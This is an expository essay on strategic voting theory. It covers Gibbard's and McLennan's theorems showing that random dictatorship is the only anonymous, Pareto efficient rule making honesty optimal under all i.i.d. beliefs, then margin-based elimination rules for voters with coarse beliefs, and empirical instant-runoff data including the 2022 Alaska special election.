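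*Ordinal Bayesian incentive-compatible voting rules with correlated belief under betweenness property* (Bose and Roy, 2023) gives a sufficient condition for a rule to be ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible (OBIC), and to remain so when beliefs shift a little, in settings where positive and negative correlation coexist.

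## Honest voting for every i.i.d. belief leaves only random dictatorship

Under plurality, honest voting is exactly optimal for a voter who thinks her favourite is at least as popular as every rival, but not for one who believes polls that show her favourite trailing. A designer who doesn't know what voters believe would like honest voting to be exactly optimal under every i.i.d. belief. Random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and elects her favourite, has this property because it is strategy-proof. With three or more candidates, no other anonymous and Pareto efficient rule has it.

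### Gibbard's theorem on rules that use chance

The result builds on Gibbard's 1977 theorem that every strategy-proof rule is a random mixture of unilateral rules, where only one fixed voter's ballot affects the outcome, and duple rules, where only two fixed candidates can ever win. The odds in the mixture do not depend on the ballots.

Gibbard gives three examples and calls all of them unattractive. The first is random dictatorship. The second draws two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them, which is strategy-proof because majority rule between two candidates is. The third tosses a coin to choose between the other two rules.

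The rule that draws two candidates is not Pareto efficient. If there are three candidates and everyone ranks A first, the rule still draws B and C a third of the time. Every duple rule has the same problem, since everyone might prefer some third candidate to both of its possible winners. A Pareto efficient mixture therefore contains only unilateral rules. Each of these must elect its own voter's favourite, because a rule that elected y when its voter preferred x would still elect y when everyone else preferred x too. So with three or more candidates, a strategy-proof and Pareto efficient rule is a lottery over dictatorships, a corollary that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein. If the rule is also anonymous, every voter has the same chance of being the dictator, which makes it random dictatorship.

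Random dictatorship is a poor voting rule. If A, B and C have 45, 40 and 15 per cent of first places, C wins with probability 15 per cent. The rule also never elects a compromise candidate whom no one ranks first. Suppose half the voters rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, with utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for their first, second and third choices. Random dictatorship elects A or C with equal probability, which gives every voter an expected utility of 0.5, while electing B would give every voter 0.9. Gibbard proves that a strategy-proof rule must be an ordinary dictatorship if it never produces a lottery when every voter prefers some other lottery.

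*Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) mentions the same two drawbacks and notes that Gibbard's theorem depends on the exact definition of strategy-proofness. Gibbard counts a lie as profitable if it raises the voter's expected utility for at least one utility function consistent with their ranking. If a lie counts only when it does so for every such function, then every deterministic rule has strategy-proof rules arbitrarily close to it.

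### McLennan's theorem

McLennan (2011), in *Manipulation in elections with uncertain preferences*, keeps Gibbard's treatment of utilities but requires only that no voter can gain by reporting a false ranking under any i.i.d. belief, whatever her true ranking and utilities. With at least three candidates, any anonymous and Pareto efficient rule, possibly randomised, that meets this requirement is random dictatorship.

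This result assumes much less than Gibbard's corollary, because a voter may gain by lying at some profiles, as long as the lie does not help her on average under any i.i.d. belief.

A set X of candidates heads a ranking if the ranking places every member of X above every non-member. The main step of the proof is the lemma that if X heads both P and P′, a voter who switches from P to P′ never changes the chance that a member of X wins, whatever the other ballots are. For example, when X = {A}, the order of B and C on a ballot with A first has no effect on A's chance of winning.

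Plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking violates the lemma even with three voters. Suppose one voter ranks C, B, A and considers submitting B, C, A, so that X = {B, C} takes the top two places in both rankings. Plurality counts only first places, so there are six cases for the other two voters' first choices, ignoring order.

| Favourites of the other two | Winner if she votes honestly | Winner if she lies | Change in the chance that B or C wins | Probability under the belief below |
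|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | A | A | 0 | 0.227 |
| A and B | A | B | +1 | 0.454 |
| A and C | C | A | −1 | 0.045 |
| B and B | B | B | 0 | 0.227 |
| B and C | C | B | 0 | 0.045 |
| C and C | C | C | 0 | 0.002 |

The lie matters to X in two cases, helping her if the others favour A and B and hurting her if they favour A and C. The first case is more likely than the second whenever she believes that C is less popular than B. The last column uses a belief in which A and B are equally popular and C is a tenth as popular as either. Under this belief, the lie raises the chance that B or C wins by 0.41. If her utilities are 1 for C, 0.9 for B and 0 for A, her expected gain is 0.36.

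### Tilting the belief

The general proof gives such a belief for every anonymous rule that violates the lemma. The version below follows the working paper of the same title, McLennan (2007), with one correction.

Fix P, P′ and a set X of alternatives that both rankings place above all others. Because the rule is anonymous, the other ballots affect the outcome only through their counts, meaning how many other voters submit each ranking. Let M be the set of counts at which switching from P to P′ changes the probability that the winner is in X. The lemma holds if M is always empty, so suppose it is not.

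Each list of counts is a point in a space with one axis for each ranking. The convex hull of M is the smallest convex shape that contains all of M. Its corners, or extreme points, do not lie between any other points of the shape, and they all belong to M. Pick a corner b. Since b lies outside the convex hull of the other points of M, a flat surface separates it from them. In numbers, there is a weight ℓ_Q for each ranking Q such that

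Σ ℓ_Q · b_Q < Σ ℓ_Q · a_Q

for every other a in M, where a_Q and b_Q are the numbers of ballots for Q.

Now take a number α between 0 and 1 and let the voter believe that each other ballot is Q with a probability φ(Q) proportional to α^(ℓ_Q). The probability of any particular list of ballots with counts a is then proportional to α raised to the power Σ ℓ_Q · a_Q. Within M, this exponent is smallest at b. As α shrinks towards zero, b therefore becomes overwhelmingly more likely than the rest of M put together. (Several lists of ballots can have the same counts, but how many there are does not depend on α.)

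Outside M the switch makes no difference to X. So when α is small enough, the switch changes X's expected chance in the same direction as it does at b. If the chance rises, a voter whose true ranking is P can gain by submitting P′ if her utility is close to 1 for every member of X and close to 0 for every other candidate. Such a utility function is consistent with her ranking because X is at the top of it. If the chance falls, a voter whose true ranking is P′ can gain by submitting P. In either case, a voter with an i.i.d. belief can gain by lying, which contradicts the assumption about the rule.

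In McLennan's own version, M contains only the counts at which the switch raises X's chance. This leaves a gap. In the three-voter election, M would contain a single point, where the others favour A and B, and the inequality would not restrict the weights. The resulting belief could then make C more popular than B, and the lie would do more harm than good. Including the harmful counts in M closes the gap.

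### Why it has to be a corner

McLennan also uses three voters to explain why a voter who gains by lying at one profile may not gain on average under any i.i.d. belief. Suppose voter 1 gains by lying when voter 2 submits Q and voter 3 submits R. Under an i.i.d. belief, it is equally likely that voter 2 submits R and voter 3 submits Q. If these mixed cases are much more likely than both voters submitting Q, then both submitting R must be more likely still.

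The following artificial rule shows the consequence. Suppose one voter puts A first and each of the other two submits either BCA or CBA. If the first voter submits ABC, A wins when the other two agree and B wins when they disagree. If she submits ACB, B wins when they agree and A wins when they disagree. For all other combinations of ballots, the order of B and C below A makes no difference.

A voter who ranks A, B, C would gain by submitting ACB if she knew that the other two voters disagreed. If each of them submits BCA with probability p and CBA with probability q, they disagree with probability 2pq and agree with probability p² + q². Agreement is at least as likely as disagreement, because the difference is (p − q)². She therefore never gains from the lie under an i.i.d. belief, and the rule would look safe if we checked only her.

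In terms of counts, M consists of the three points 2–0, 1–1 and 0–2. The profitable point, 1–1, is halfway between the other two, so no tilt can make it dominate both. The corner 2–0 dominates when p is close to 1. There, switching from ABC to ACB lowers A's chance, so a voter who ranks A, C, B has a reason to submit ABC. Her lie raises A's chance by (p − q)², which is 0.64 if p is 0.9 and q is 0.1.

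### From the lemma to random dictatorship

The rest of the proof uses tools from Gibbard's paper. Suppose that a voter swaps two adjacent candidates x and y on her ballot, and let z be another candidate. The set of candidates above z and the same set with z added are both at the top of her ballot before and after the swap. By the lemma, the chance that the winner is in each set stays the same. The difference between these chances is z's chance of winning, so that stays the same too. The swap can therefore only move probability between x and y.

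Gibbard shows that, for rules that satisfy the lemma, the amount moved is the sum of a term that depends only on how the voters order x against y and a term that depends only on the ballot on which the swap takes place. If everybody ranks z first, z is certain to win by Pareto efficiency, so the swap moves nothing, however the voters order x and y. The first term is therefore constant, and a swap below first place moves no probability at any profile. So the rule depends only on first places, and when a voter swaps her first and second choices, the amount moved does not depend on anyone else's ballot.

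We can find this amount by starting with a profile in which all n voters rank x first and y second, then having the voters swap x and y one at a time. Over the n steps, x's chance of winning falls from 1 to 0. Anonymity makes all the steps equal, so each ballot adds 1/n to the winning chance of the candidate it ranks first, which is random dictatorship.

### Why the rule has to be anonymous

Without anonymity, some Pareto efficient rules make honesty optimal under every i.i.d. belief but are not strategy-proof. McLennan shows their existence by comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. With three voters, one can write such a rule down.

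One rule is the same as random dictatorship except at profiles that contain one ballot each of ABC, BCA and CAB, where random dictatorship elects each candidate with probability 1/3. If the ballots of voters 1, 2 and 3 follow the cyclic order ABC, BCA, CAB (starting anywhere), this rule elects A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. If they follow the reverse order, it elects C with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3.

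A voter with an i.i.d. belief considers the two possible assignments of the other ballots equally likely, and each assignment produces a different direction. Under her belief, each candidate's chance of winning therefore still averages a third. Every ballot gives her the same expected utility as under random dictatorship, so honesty is optimal. But suppose that voter 3 ranks C, A, B and knows that the first two ballots are ABC and BCA. Her favourite cannot win if she votes honestly, so whatever her utilities, she prefers to vote CBA, which gives each candidate a one-third chance.

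The other ballots can be rearranged in (n − 1)! ways, so the room for such constructions grows very quickly with the number of voters. McLennan considers them trivial additions. Shuffling the ballots among the voters at random before applying any such rule gives exactly random dictatorship.

### An electorate of unknown size

Because voters rarely know how many others will turn out, the 2007 paper extends the theorem to Myerson's Poisson model, in which the number of ballots of each kind is an independent Poisson variable. McLennan chose this model partly because a voter's own turnout gives her no information about anyone else's, so her belief about the other voters is the same as an outsider's belief about the whole electorate.

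The rule now has to work for electorates of every size, and M may be infinite. McLennan takes the smallest number of other voters at which the switch matters and picks a corner among the counts of that size. To make larger electorates negligible, the belief then shrinks the expected number of voters of every kind towards zero.

So in this version, the voter who has a reason to lie in the proof expects almost nobody else to vote. The proof is still valid, because the theorem requires honesty under all Poisson beliefs, but it shows nothing about voters who expect a large turnout.

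### When unanimous favourites may lose with a small probability

Pareto efficiency allows no exceptions, though a randomised rule that violated it once in a trillion elections would bother nobody. Leung and colleagues show that allowing such rare violations does not make better rules possible.

The result needs only a weak condition on who wins. For each candidate x, there must be at least one profile where every ballot ranks x first and x wins with probability at least 1 − ε. If an anonymous rule for three or more candidates meets this condition and makes honesty optimal under every i.i.d. belief, then it is O(ε)-close to random dictatorship. This means that at every profile, each candidate's chance of winning differs from her share of first places by at most a constant times ε. The constant doesn't depend on the number of voters, and the proof gives a value just under 200m for m candidates,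 or just under 600 for three. If ε is zero, the rule is exactly random dictatorship, so the result implies McLennan's theorem.

One profile for each candidate x is enough because swapping neighbours below x can turn it into any other profile with x at the top. By the lemma, these swaps don't change x's chance of winning.

The difficulty was keeping the error from growing with n. McLennan's argument changes one ballot at a time and takes about n steps. If each step introduces an error of order ε, the total error is of order εn. With 10,000 voters and ε = 1/10,000, the total is of order 1, which makes the bound uninformative because any two probabilities differ by at most 1. Such a bound could not rule out an exactly honest rule that elected a Pareto dominated candidate once in 10,000 elections and was otherwise far from random dictatorship.

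One way Leung and colleagues avoid the accumulation is to treat all voters who favour x as a group when showing that lower places on the ballots hardly matter. They change these voters' ballots by swapping candidates ranked below x. Each swap changes the candidates' chances by the same amount as it would if everyone else had also put x first. If everyone did, x would win with probability at least 1 − ε before and after every swap, so all the swaps together can change any candidate's chance by at most ε. Repeating this for each of the m possible favourites gives a total change of at most mε, however many voters there are.

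The second argument shows that a candidate's chance of winning is approximately linear in the number of voters who rank her first. Let r be the largest distance from the line, and suppose it occurs when q voters rank x first, with q at most half the electorate. The earlier steps imply that doubling the number of supporters doubles x's chance, up to an error of order ε. The distance at 2q is therefore 2r, up to an error of the same order. No distance exceeds r, so r must be of order ε. If q is more than half the electorate, the same argument applies to the other n − q voters.

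This bound is optimal up to a constant factor. Suppose there are three candidates, and a rule uses random dictatorship with probability 1 − 3ε and otherwise holds a majority vote between two candidates drawn at random. This rule is strategy-proof and elects a unanimous favourite with probability 1 − ε, but at some profiles the candidates' chances of winning differ from those under random dictatorship by an amount proportional to ε.

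### How this fits with vanishing gains

By Azevedo and Budish's theorem, the expected gain from lying under any anonymous voting rule goes to zero as the electorate grows, for each fixed i.i.d. belief with full support. McLennan's theorem implies that if an anonymous, Pareto efficient rule is not random dictatorship at some n, then a voter with some i.i.d. belief expects to gain by lying at that n. The two theorems are consistent because that belief can change with n and the gain can be tiny.

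Suppose 10,002 voters use random dictatorship, except that A wins for certain if exactly 1,667 voters submit each of the six rankings of A, B and C. This rule is anonymous, and it is Pareto efficient because every candidate is somebody's favourite when the exception applies. By the theorem, some voter can gain by lying. For example, consider a voter who ranks A, B, C and cares almost only about A, but submits ACB. Her lie triggers the exception if the other ballots are one ACB short of it, and prevents the exception if they are one ABC short. Under an i.i.d. belief φ, the first event is φ(ABC)/φ(ACB) times as likely as the second, so she gains by lying whenever she thinks ABC is more common than ACB.

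The most that any voter can gain in this way is about 3 × 10⁻¹², or three millionths of a cent on a utility scale worth $10,000. She gains this much only if she thinks all six rankings are almost equally common, with ABC about 3.5 per cent more common than ACB. A larger difference reduces her gain. If she thinks ACB is only a tenth as common as each of the other rankings, the helpful event is ten times as likely as the harmful one, but both are so improbable that her gain is about 10⁻⁹⁷⁰.

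Another way to reduce the gain is to dilute a manipulable rule, for example by using plurality with probability δ and random dictatorship otherwise. Lying gains nothing under random dictatorship and at most 1 under plurality, so nobody gains more than δ at any profile. When δ is small enough, this rule conflicts with a theorem stated by Birrell and Pass, that only mixtures of unilateral and duple rules keep every gain below order 1/n. (Leung and colleagues cite it with a threshold of 1/n².) The diluted rule is not such a mixture for any δ > 0. It always elects a unanimous favourite, so the mixture could not include duple rules, and the effect of one ballot depends on the others, which cannot happen in a mixture of unilateral rules alone. The proof shows that honesty is optimal for voters whose utilities are evenly spaced, but Gibbard's theorem requires this for all utilities.

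Both of these rules are nearly random dictatorship, but a rule can keep gains small without resembling it. With 10,000 other voters and three candidates, plurality never lets a voter with an i.i.d. belief gain more than 0.008. Birrell and Pass prove that any deterministic rule has an approximation that keeps gains small at every profile, even for a voter who knows all the ballots. The approximation elects each candidate with probability proportional to 1 − ξd, or never if that is negative, where ξ is a small constant and d is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for her to win under the original rule. Changing one ballot changes each d by at most one, so the probabilities barely change.

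With 100 million voters, three candidates and a maximum gain from lying of 0.001, the constant ξ is about 1/12,000. If the original rule is plurality, a leader ahead by about 24,000 votes is certain to win under the modified rule, since each changed ballot moves the margin by at most two votes. The modified rule is anonymous and, with this many voters, Pareto efficient, so McLennan's theorem implies that there is some i.i.d. belief under which a voter gains by lying. But the gain is at most 0.001, and the rule agrees with plurality in all but the closest races. The maximum gain allowed has to be larger than order 1/n for the approximation to be good. Deterministic rules have less freedom, because a ballot that affects the result at all changes the winner outright, and Carroll's lower bounds limit how small their maximum gain from lying can be.

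### Whether i.i.d. beliefs are realistic

No voter's belief is exactly i.i.d. McLennan gives the example of married couples, whose votes people expect to be correlated. But he points out that an impossibility theorem gets stronger as the set of beliefs gets smaller. If no acceptable rule makes honesty optimal under every i.i.d. belief, then none does so under every belief in a larger set that includes the i.i.d. ones. He sees no need to defend the assumption as realistic, and says critics should argue instead that "certain i.i.d. beliefs do not need to be considered".

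The reply works against anyone who would add more beliefs. It is weaker against someone who thinks that real voters are always unsure of the vote shares, because uncertain beliefs would then replace the i.i.d. ones. However, the gain from a given lie varies continuously with φ, so a lie that helps a voter with one i.i.d. belief also helps a voter whose uncertainty is confined to a small enough neighbourhood of that belief. Under the rule with a single exception, the lie would help even a voter who was unsure of all six probabilities, as long as she was certain that ABC was more common than ACB.

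A voter who does not know the profile has to average over the ways her ballot might matter. McLennan studied i.i.d. beliefs partly because he thought they imitate this averaging reasonably well. If they do, a rule that never rewarded voters with such beliefs for lying would have deserved serious attention even though it was not strategy-proof.

The belief used in the proof depends on the rule and the number of voters, and it may need probabilities that differ very slightly or lie very close to zero. A critic might exclude such beliefs, as Leung and colleagues do by restricting the probabilities to a grid.

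## Elimination with a margin, for voters with coarse beliefs

Leung and colleagues doubt that real voters hold beliefs as finely tuned as those in McLennan's proof. They restrict the probabilities in voters' beliefs to a grid and find that a rule close to plurality then keeps the expected gain from lying exponentially small.

### Beliefs on a grid

An i.i.d. belief is α-coarse if the probabilities of all the rankings are multiples of some number β that is at least α. Because the probabilities add up to 1, β must be 1/k for some whole number k that is at most 1/α. An α-coarse belief is therefore one that a voter could form by asking k people for their rankings and using the proportions of their answers as the probabilities. If α is 0.05, she would ask at most 20 people.

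Leung and colleagues defend the restriction partly by citing research in psychology and behavioural economics suggesting that people think in categories and turn a precise probability into something like "high" or "very low". They also observe that ordinary ways of learning from a sample produce coarse beliefs. A voter who sees ℓ ballots and adopts their frequencies has a 1/ℓ-coarse belief. A more careful voter might start by treating all distributions φ as equally likely, update by Bayes' rule and use the posterior mean. With three candidates, a ranking seen c times then gets probability (c + 1)/(6 + ℓ), so after 14 ballots all her probabilities are multiples of 0.05.

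A rule is large-scale ε-strategy-proof for coarse i.i.d. beliefs if there is a polynomial p such that, for every α and every n ≥ p(1/α), no voter with an α-coarse i.i.d. belief can expect to gain more than ε(n) by lying. The same polynomial has to work for every α, so the number of voters required may grow as the grid gets finer, but at most polynomially in 1/α.

Plurality fails this test for any exponentially small ε. With three candidates, a voter has the most to gain from misreporting when she believes that each other voter will choose between two of the candidates with probability ½ each. This belief is about as coarse as a belief can be, and under it she can gain about 0.80/√N.

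### Repeated plurality elimination

The designer picks a number δ between 0 and ½. The rule then works as follows:

1. Count the first places and find the highest total.
2. Drop every candidate who is more than n^(1/2+δ) votes behind that total.
3. Strike the dropped candidates from all ballots, so that each ballot counts for the highest remaining candidate on it, and return to step 1.
4. When a count drops nobody, elect the remaining candidate with the most first places.

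With a million voters and δ = ¼, the margin is about 31,600 votes, or 3.2 per cent of the electorate. Suppose a voter ranks C first, B second and A last, and believes that each other voter puts A first with probability 0.4, B with 0.4 and C with 0.2. Under plurality she has a reason to vote for B instead of C, because A and B tie with probability 0.0004. Under the new rule, C will almost certainly trail by about 200,000 votes and drop out, and the voter's honest ballot will then count for B. If C's other supporters divide evenly between A and B, the last count is a majority vote between those two, and her honest ballot helps B as much as ranking B first would.

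The rule is Pareto efficient. If everyone ranks x above y, then x never has fewer first places than y, so y can only reach the last count if x does too, where y has no first places. In the first count, the winner is never behind the leader by more than the margin. In a very large electorate the margin is a tiny share of the votes, so the rule elects the plurality winner unless the race is close.

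### Why the gain is exponentially small

The proof uses the fact that, on the grid, two candidates' expected shares at any count are either equal or at least α apart. A candidate's expected share is the sum of the probabilities of the rankings that place her above the other remaining candidates. Those probabilities are multiples of β, so the difference between two expected shares is also a multiple of β, and is therefore either zero or at least α.

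The elimination can also be run on expected shares instead of actual votes, with no margin. Each round removes every candidate whose expected share is below the highest and recomputes the shares, until all the remaining candidates have the same expected share. This final set, K, depends on the voter's belief but not on her ballot.

The actual elimination almost certainly ends with K as well. Take two candidates with equal expected shares at some count. The difference between their totals is a sum of N independent terms between −1 and 1 with mean zero, so by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that it exceeds the margin is at most

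2 · exp(−n^(1+2δ)/(2N)) ≤ 2 · exp(−n^(2δ)/2).

For a million voters and δ = ¼ this is 2e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The difference has a standard deviation of at most 1,000 votes, so it would have to be more than 31 standard deviations from its mean.

If one candidate is ahead of another in expectation, her expected lead is at least αN votes. When n is at least (3/α + 1)^(1/(1/2−δ)), this expected lead is at least three times the margin. The trailing candidate then survives only if the actual lead falls below its mean by at least twice the margin, which happens with probability at most exp(−2n^(2δ)).

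The voter's own ballot shifts each total by at most one vote, which barely changes these bounds. There are at most m counts, and the belief fixes in advance which candidates should remain at each one. A union bound therefore increases the bound on the chance of any mistake by a factor that depends only on m. Whatever ballot she submits, K survives with probability at least 1 − e^(−Ω(n^(2δ))), where Ω(x) means at least a positive constant times x.

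In the last count, the voter considers all members of K equally popular, so she has no reason to lie under plurality, by the symmetry argument in an earlier section.

Leung and colleagues combine these two parts in a general theorem. If the first stage of a rule keeps a set K with probability at least 1 − η, whatever ballot the voter submits, and honesty is optimal for her in the second stage when K remains, then she gains at most 2η in expected utility by lying. The proof compares the rule with one that always keeps K, under which honesty is optimal. For any given ballot, the two rules can produce different outcomes only when the first stage doesn't keep K, so her expected utilities under them differ by at most η. An honest ballot can therefore do worse under the actual rule by at most η, and a lie can do better by at most η.

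Leung and colleagues allow any tie-break in the last step, but if three or more candidates survive, the symmetry argument requires breaking ties by lot. With alphabetical tie-breaking, the gain from misreporting can then be of order 1/N, which is not exponentially small. If only two candidates survive, any tie-break works because the last count is majority rule.

### How many voters it takes

The difficulty in applying the theorem is that the smallest expected lead on the grid has to be clearly larger than the margin. With δ = ¼ the two are equal when n is 1/α⁴, which is 160,000 for a grid of 0.05 and 100 million for a grid of 0.01. These figures give the right order of magnitude, but at exactly those sizes the rule works worst, because a candidate with the smallest possible deficit survives about half the time. The bound improves quickly after that. For a grid of 0.05:

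| Voters | Margin | Smallest expected lead | Bound on the chance that the trailing candidate survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1 |
| 300,000 | 12,819 | 15,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 500,000 | 18,803 | 25,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 31,623 | 50,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷⁴ |

The explicit condition in the proof is stricter because it requires a lead of three margins. Meeting it takes 13.8 million voters for a grid of 0.05 and 8.2 billion, about the population of the world, for a grid of 0.01.

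A smaller δ reduces the number of voters needed but weakens the bound on the gain. For three values of δ, the table gives the condition from the proof, as well as the margin and the bound with a million voters and equally popular candidates.

| δ | Margin | Chance that equals end up further apart | Voters needed, grid of 0.05 | Voters needed, grid of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻²² | 227,000 | 27 million |
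| 1/4 | 31,623 | 10⁻²¹⁷ | 13.8 million | 8.2 billion |
| 1/3 | 100,000 | 10⁻²¹⁷¹ | 52 billion | 740 trillion |

For realistic elections, 1/6 looks like the better choice, since the difference between a gain below 10⁻²¹ and one below 10⁻²¹⁶ doesn't matter in practice. A designer who knew α could do even better by setting the margin at αn/2. The rule uses a power of n so that the same rule works for every α once the electorate is large enough.

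### How coarse people's beliefs are

People round a lot when surveys ask them for probabilities. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, studied answers from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey that asks for the percent chance of events such as losing a job or living to 75. Nearly all the answers are multiples of 5 or 10. However, about half the respondents give finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and people with more education and higher cognitive scores round less.

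Beliefs need not lie on a grid even if the answers do. Giustinelli and colleagues treat each answer as an interval that contains the person's true belief, and an earlier paper by two of them suggested that people round to simplify communication or to convey that they know only roughly. A voter who says 45 per cent to mean somewhere between 42 and 48 may consider every vote share in that range possible.

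The finer answers at the ends of the scale are awkward too. The definition requires a single β for all the rankings, so a voter who gives one ranking a 1 per cent chance needs a grid of 0.01 or finer, even if her other probabilities are round numbers. The number of candidates has a similar effect. Five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways, so anyone who considers every ranking possible needs a β of 1/120 or less, and the condition in the proof then asks for 17 billion voters when δ is ¼. (The proof itself uses less than coarseness. It needs only that expected shares at each count are either equal or well apart, and many beliefs that are not coarse meet that condition.)

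Learning from samples doesn't help much either, because samples can be large. A voter who adopts the frequencies in a poll of 1,000 people has a 0.001-coarse belief. Even with an exponent of 3, the smallest that the condition allows, the election would need 27 billion voters.

### Gaps that match the margin

Under plurality, the dangerous beliefs are those in which the top two candidates have equal expected vote shares. Elimination with a margin makes those beliefs safe, but beliefs in which a candidate is expected to trail by about the margin become dangerous.

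Suppose a voter in an electorate of a million asks 95 people and hears 43 put A first, 40 put B first and 12 put C first. All of C's supporters, including the voter herself, prefer B to A. If she takes these frequencies as exact, she expects A to lead B by 3/95 of the vote, or 31,579 votes, which is 44 short of the margin. So B has roughly an even chance of surviving the first count. If B survives, C's supporters make B the winner. Otherwise A wins at once. The voter's best lie is to put B first, and the probability that this saves B from elimination is 0.0004.

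That is about half of plurality's worst case. Under plurality, the same lie with the same belief would work with a probability below 10⁻²⁴⁷, because A's three-point lead makes a tie extremely unlikely. So at this belief the new rule is worse than plurality by hundreds of orders of magnitude. By McLennan's theorem, the new rule must reward lying under some i.i.d. belief. The theorem of Leung and colleagues excludes the belief used here by requiring more voters for a grid this fine.

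Uncertainty about the shares brings the gap back for an electorate of any size. Suppose the same voter starts with no idea of the shares and updates on her 95 answers, but keeps the whole distribution instead of collapsing it to its average. A's lead then has a standard deviation of about nine percentage points in her mind. The chance that the lead is exactly one vote over the margin is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the chance of an A–B tie under plurality is nearly the same. Both shrink like 1/N. So for a voter who learns from a sample in the way Bayes' rule actually prescribes, the margin gives no real protection here. (The mixtures to which Leung and colleagues extend their result are mixtures of coarse beliefs, and this one is continuous.)

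The margin does help uncertain voters when only two candidates have real support. If a voter prefers a third candidate, her favourite drops out and her ballot moves to her second choice, whatever the gap between the top two.

The rule is not monotone, so extra support can make a winner lose. Suppose that, of a million voters, 345,000 rank A first, 330,000 rank B first and 325,000 rank C first, and that the supporters of B and C all rank A last. All three candidates are within the margin, so A wins with the most first places. Now let 6,000 of C's supporters move A to the top of their ballots. A then has 351,000 first places and C has 319,000. This gap of 32,000 exceeds the margin, so C drops out. C's remaining ballots go to B, who wins with 649,000.

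### The instant-runoff version and other variants

Leung and colleagues also propose an approximate version of instant-runoff voting. At each count, the rule drops every candidate who is within n^(1/2+δ) votes of the lowest total. If that would drop all the remaining candidates, it elects the one with the most first places. The proof is almost the same, but uses the lowest expected share in place of the highest. The bound and the number of voters are also almost the same.

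An example from Baltz (2025), in *The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote*, shows what the margin accomplishes. Baltz distinguishes two ways in which one ballot can change an instant-runoff result. A ballot is directly pivotal if it elects a candidate who is ranked on it, and indirectly pivotal if ranking one candidate causes another to win. His invented electorate uses the names from Alaska's 2022 race for the US House:

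| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | Bye, Begich, Palin, Peltola |
| 30,000 | Begich, Bye, Palin, Peltola |
| 60,000 | Palin, Peltola, Begich, Bye |
| 120,000 | Peltola, Bye, Begich, Palin |

If ties go against Bye and in favour of Palin, Palin wins. Adding one ballot that ranks Bye first, Begich second and Palin third saves Bye from elimination. Begich is eliminated instead, and his votes go to Bye. Palin is then eliminated by a single vote, and Peltola, whom the extra voter did not rank, wins.

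With δ = ¼, the margin for this electorate is about 10,800 votes, and the approximate rule drops Bye and Begich together with or without the extra ballot. Without it, Palin and Peltola tie at 120,000 votes each and Palin wins the tie-break. With it, Palin wins by one vote, so the ballot can no longer elect Peltola indirectly by changing who is eliminated. The ballot can still affect the result directly, because if ties went to Peltola instead, it would elect Palin, whom the voter prefers.

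Dropping nearly tied candidates together can also remove a candidate who ought to win. Suppose that among a million voters, 30 per cent rank A, B, C, 30 per cent rank B, C, A, and 40 per cent rank C, B, A. B would beat A head to head with 70 per cent of the vote and C with 60 per cent. But A and B are tied for last place with 30 per cent of first choices each, so the rule drops both and elects C.

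The general theorem also covers simpler rules. One of them eliminates candidates once, by a scoring rule such as Borda, and then picks a survivor without using the ballots, for instance by lot. No voter can therefore manipulate the second stage. If exactly two candidates survive, a majority vote can decide between them instead. The drawback is that when three or more candidates are close, the ballots don't affect which of them wins.

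### Honest voting in real elections

Leung and colleagues suggest that because their rules resemble those in use around the world, their results give some intuition for why strategic misreporting might not be common. That explanation would require real rules to have the margin that makes the theorem true, and neither ordinary plurality nor ordinary instant runoff has one. Suppose a voter ranks A, B, C and her belief is the last electorate, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Under ordinary instant runoff with alphabetical tie-breaking, she can make A drop out instead of B by putting B first, which works with probability about 0.001 in an electorate of a million. Her belief lies on a grid of 0.1, and the gain is larger than the most she could get under plurality with any i.i.d. belief.

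Ordinary instant runoff may still give voters little reason to lie on average. *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?* summarises a study by Eggers and Nowacki, who used 160 election surveys with about 220,000 voters to calculate how much each voter could expect to gain from her best ballot, given some uncertainty about the result. When beliefs were fairly precise and few others voted strategically, the average gain was about five times larger under plurality than under instant runoff. The difference grew as voters became less certain and others more strategic. But when beliefs were precise and the other voters were honest, a larger share of voters had something to gain under instant runoff, although each gained less.

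Baltz gets a less favourable result for instant runoff. In his simulations, a ballot is about as likely to be pivotal under one system as under the other. The two findings need not conflict, since he compares voting with staying at home, and a ballot can often be pivotal even when a false one would do no better than an honest one. The advantage of instant runoff does not come from coarse beliefs in either study.

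Data from actual ballots are consistent with this. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, examined 182 American instant-runoff elections in which nobody had a majority of first places. In 3.8 per cent of them, they found a group of voters who could have got a better result by moving a compromise candidate to the top of their ballots. Monotonicity failures were rarer. In 1.6 per cent of the elections, the winner would have lost if some voters had ranked her higher, and in 1.1 per cent a loser would have won if some voters had ranked him lower. Their search may not have found every failure, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

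(Monotone alternatives have costs of their own. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, applied five versions of Borda to 421 American elections and found that they avoid monotonicity failures but that compromise failures are more frequent than under instant runoff.)

One of the failures was the real Alaska special election of August 2022. Mary Peltola had 75,799 first-place votes, Sarah Palin 58,974 and Nick Begich 53,810. Begich was eliminated and Peltola won, although the ballots show that Begich would have beaten her head to head. Of Palin's supporters, 34,078 ranked Begich second and Peltola last. How many of them would have had to rank Begich first to elect him depends on the rule. With δ = ¼, the margin for this electorate is about 9,050 votes.

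| Rule | Palin supporters who would have to switch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instant runoff | 2,583 |
| Approximate instant runoff | 7,107 |
| Repeated plurality elimination | 12,940 |
| Plurality | 21,990 |

The margin makes the group's task harder under instant runoff and easier under plurality. The task remains possible under all four rules, since the theorem limits only what one voter can gain.

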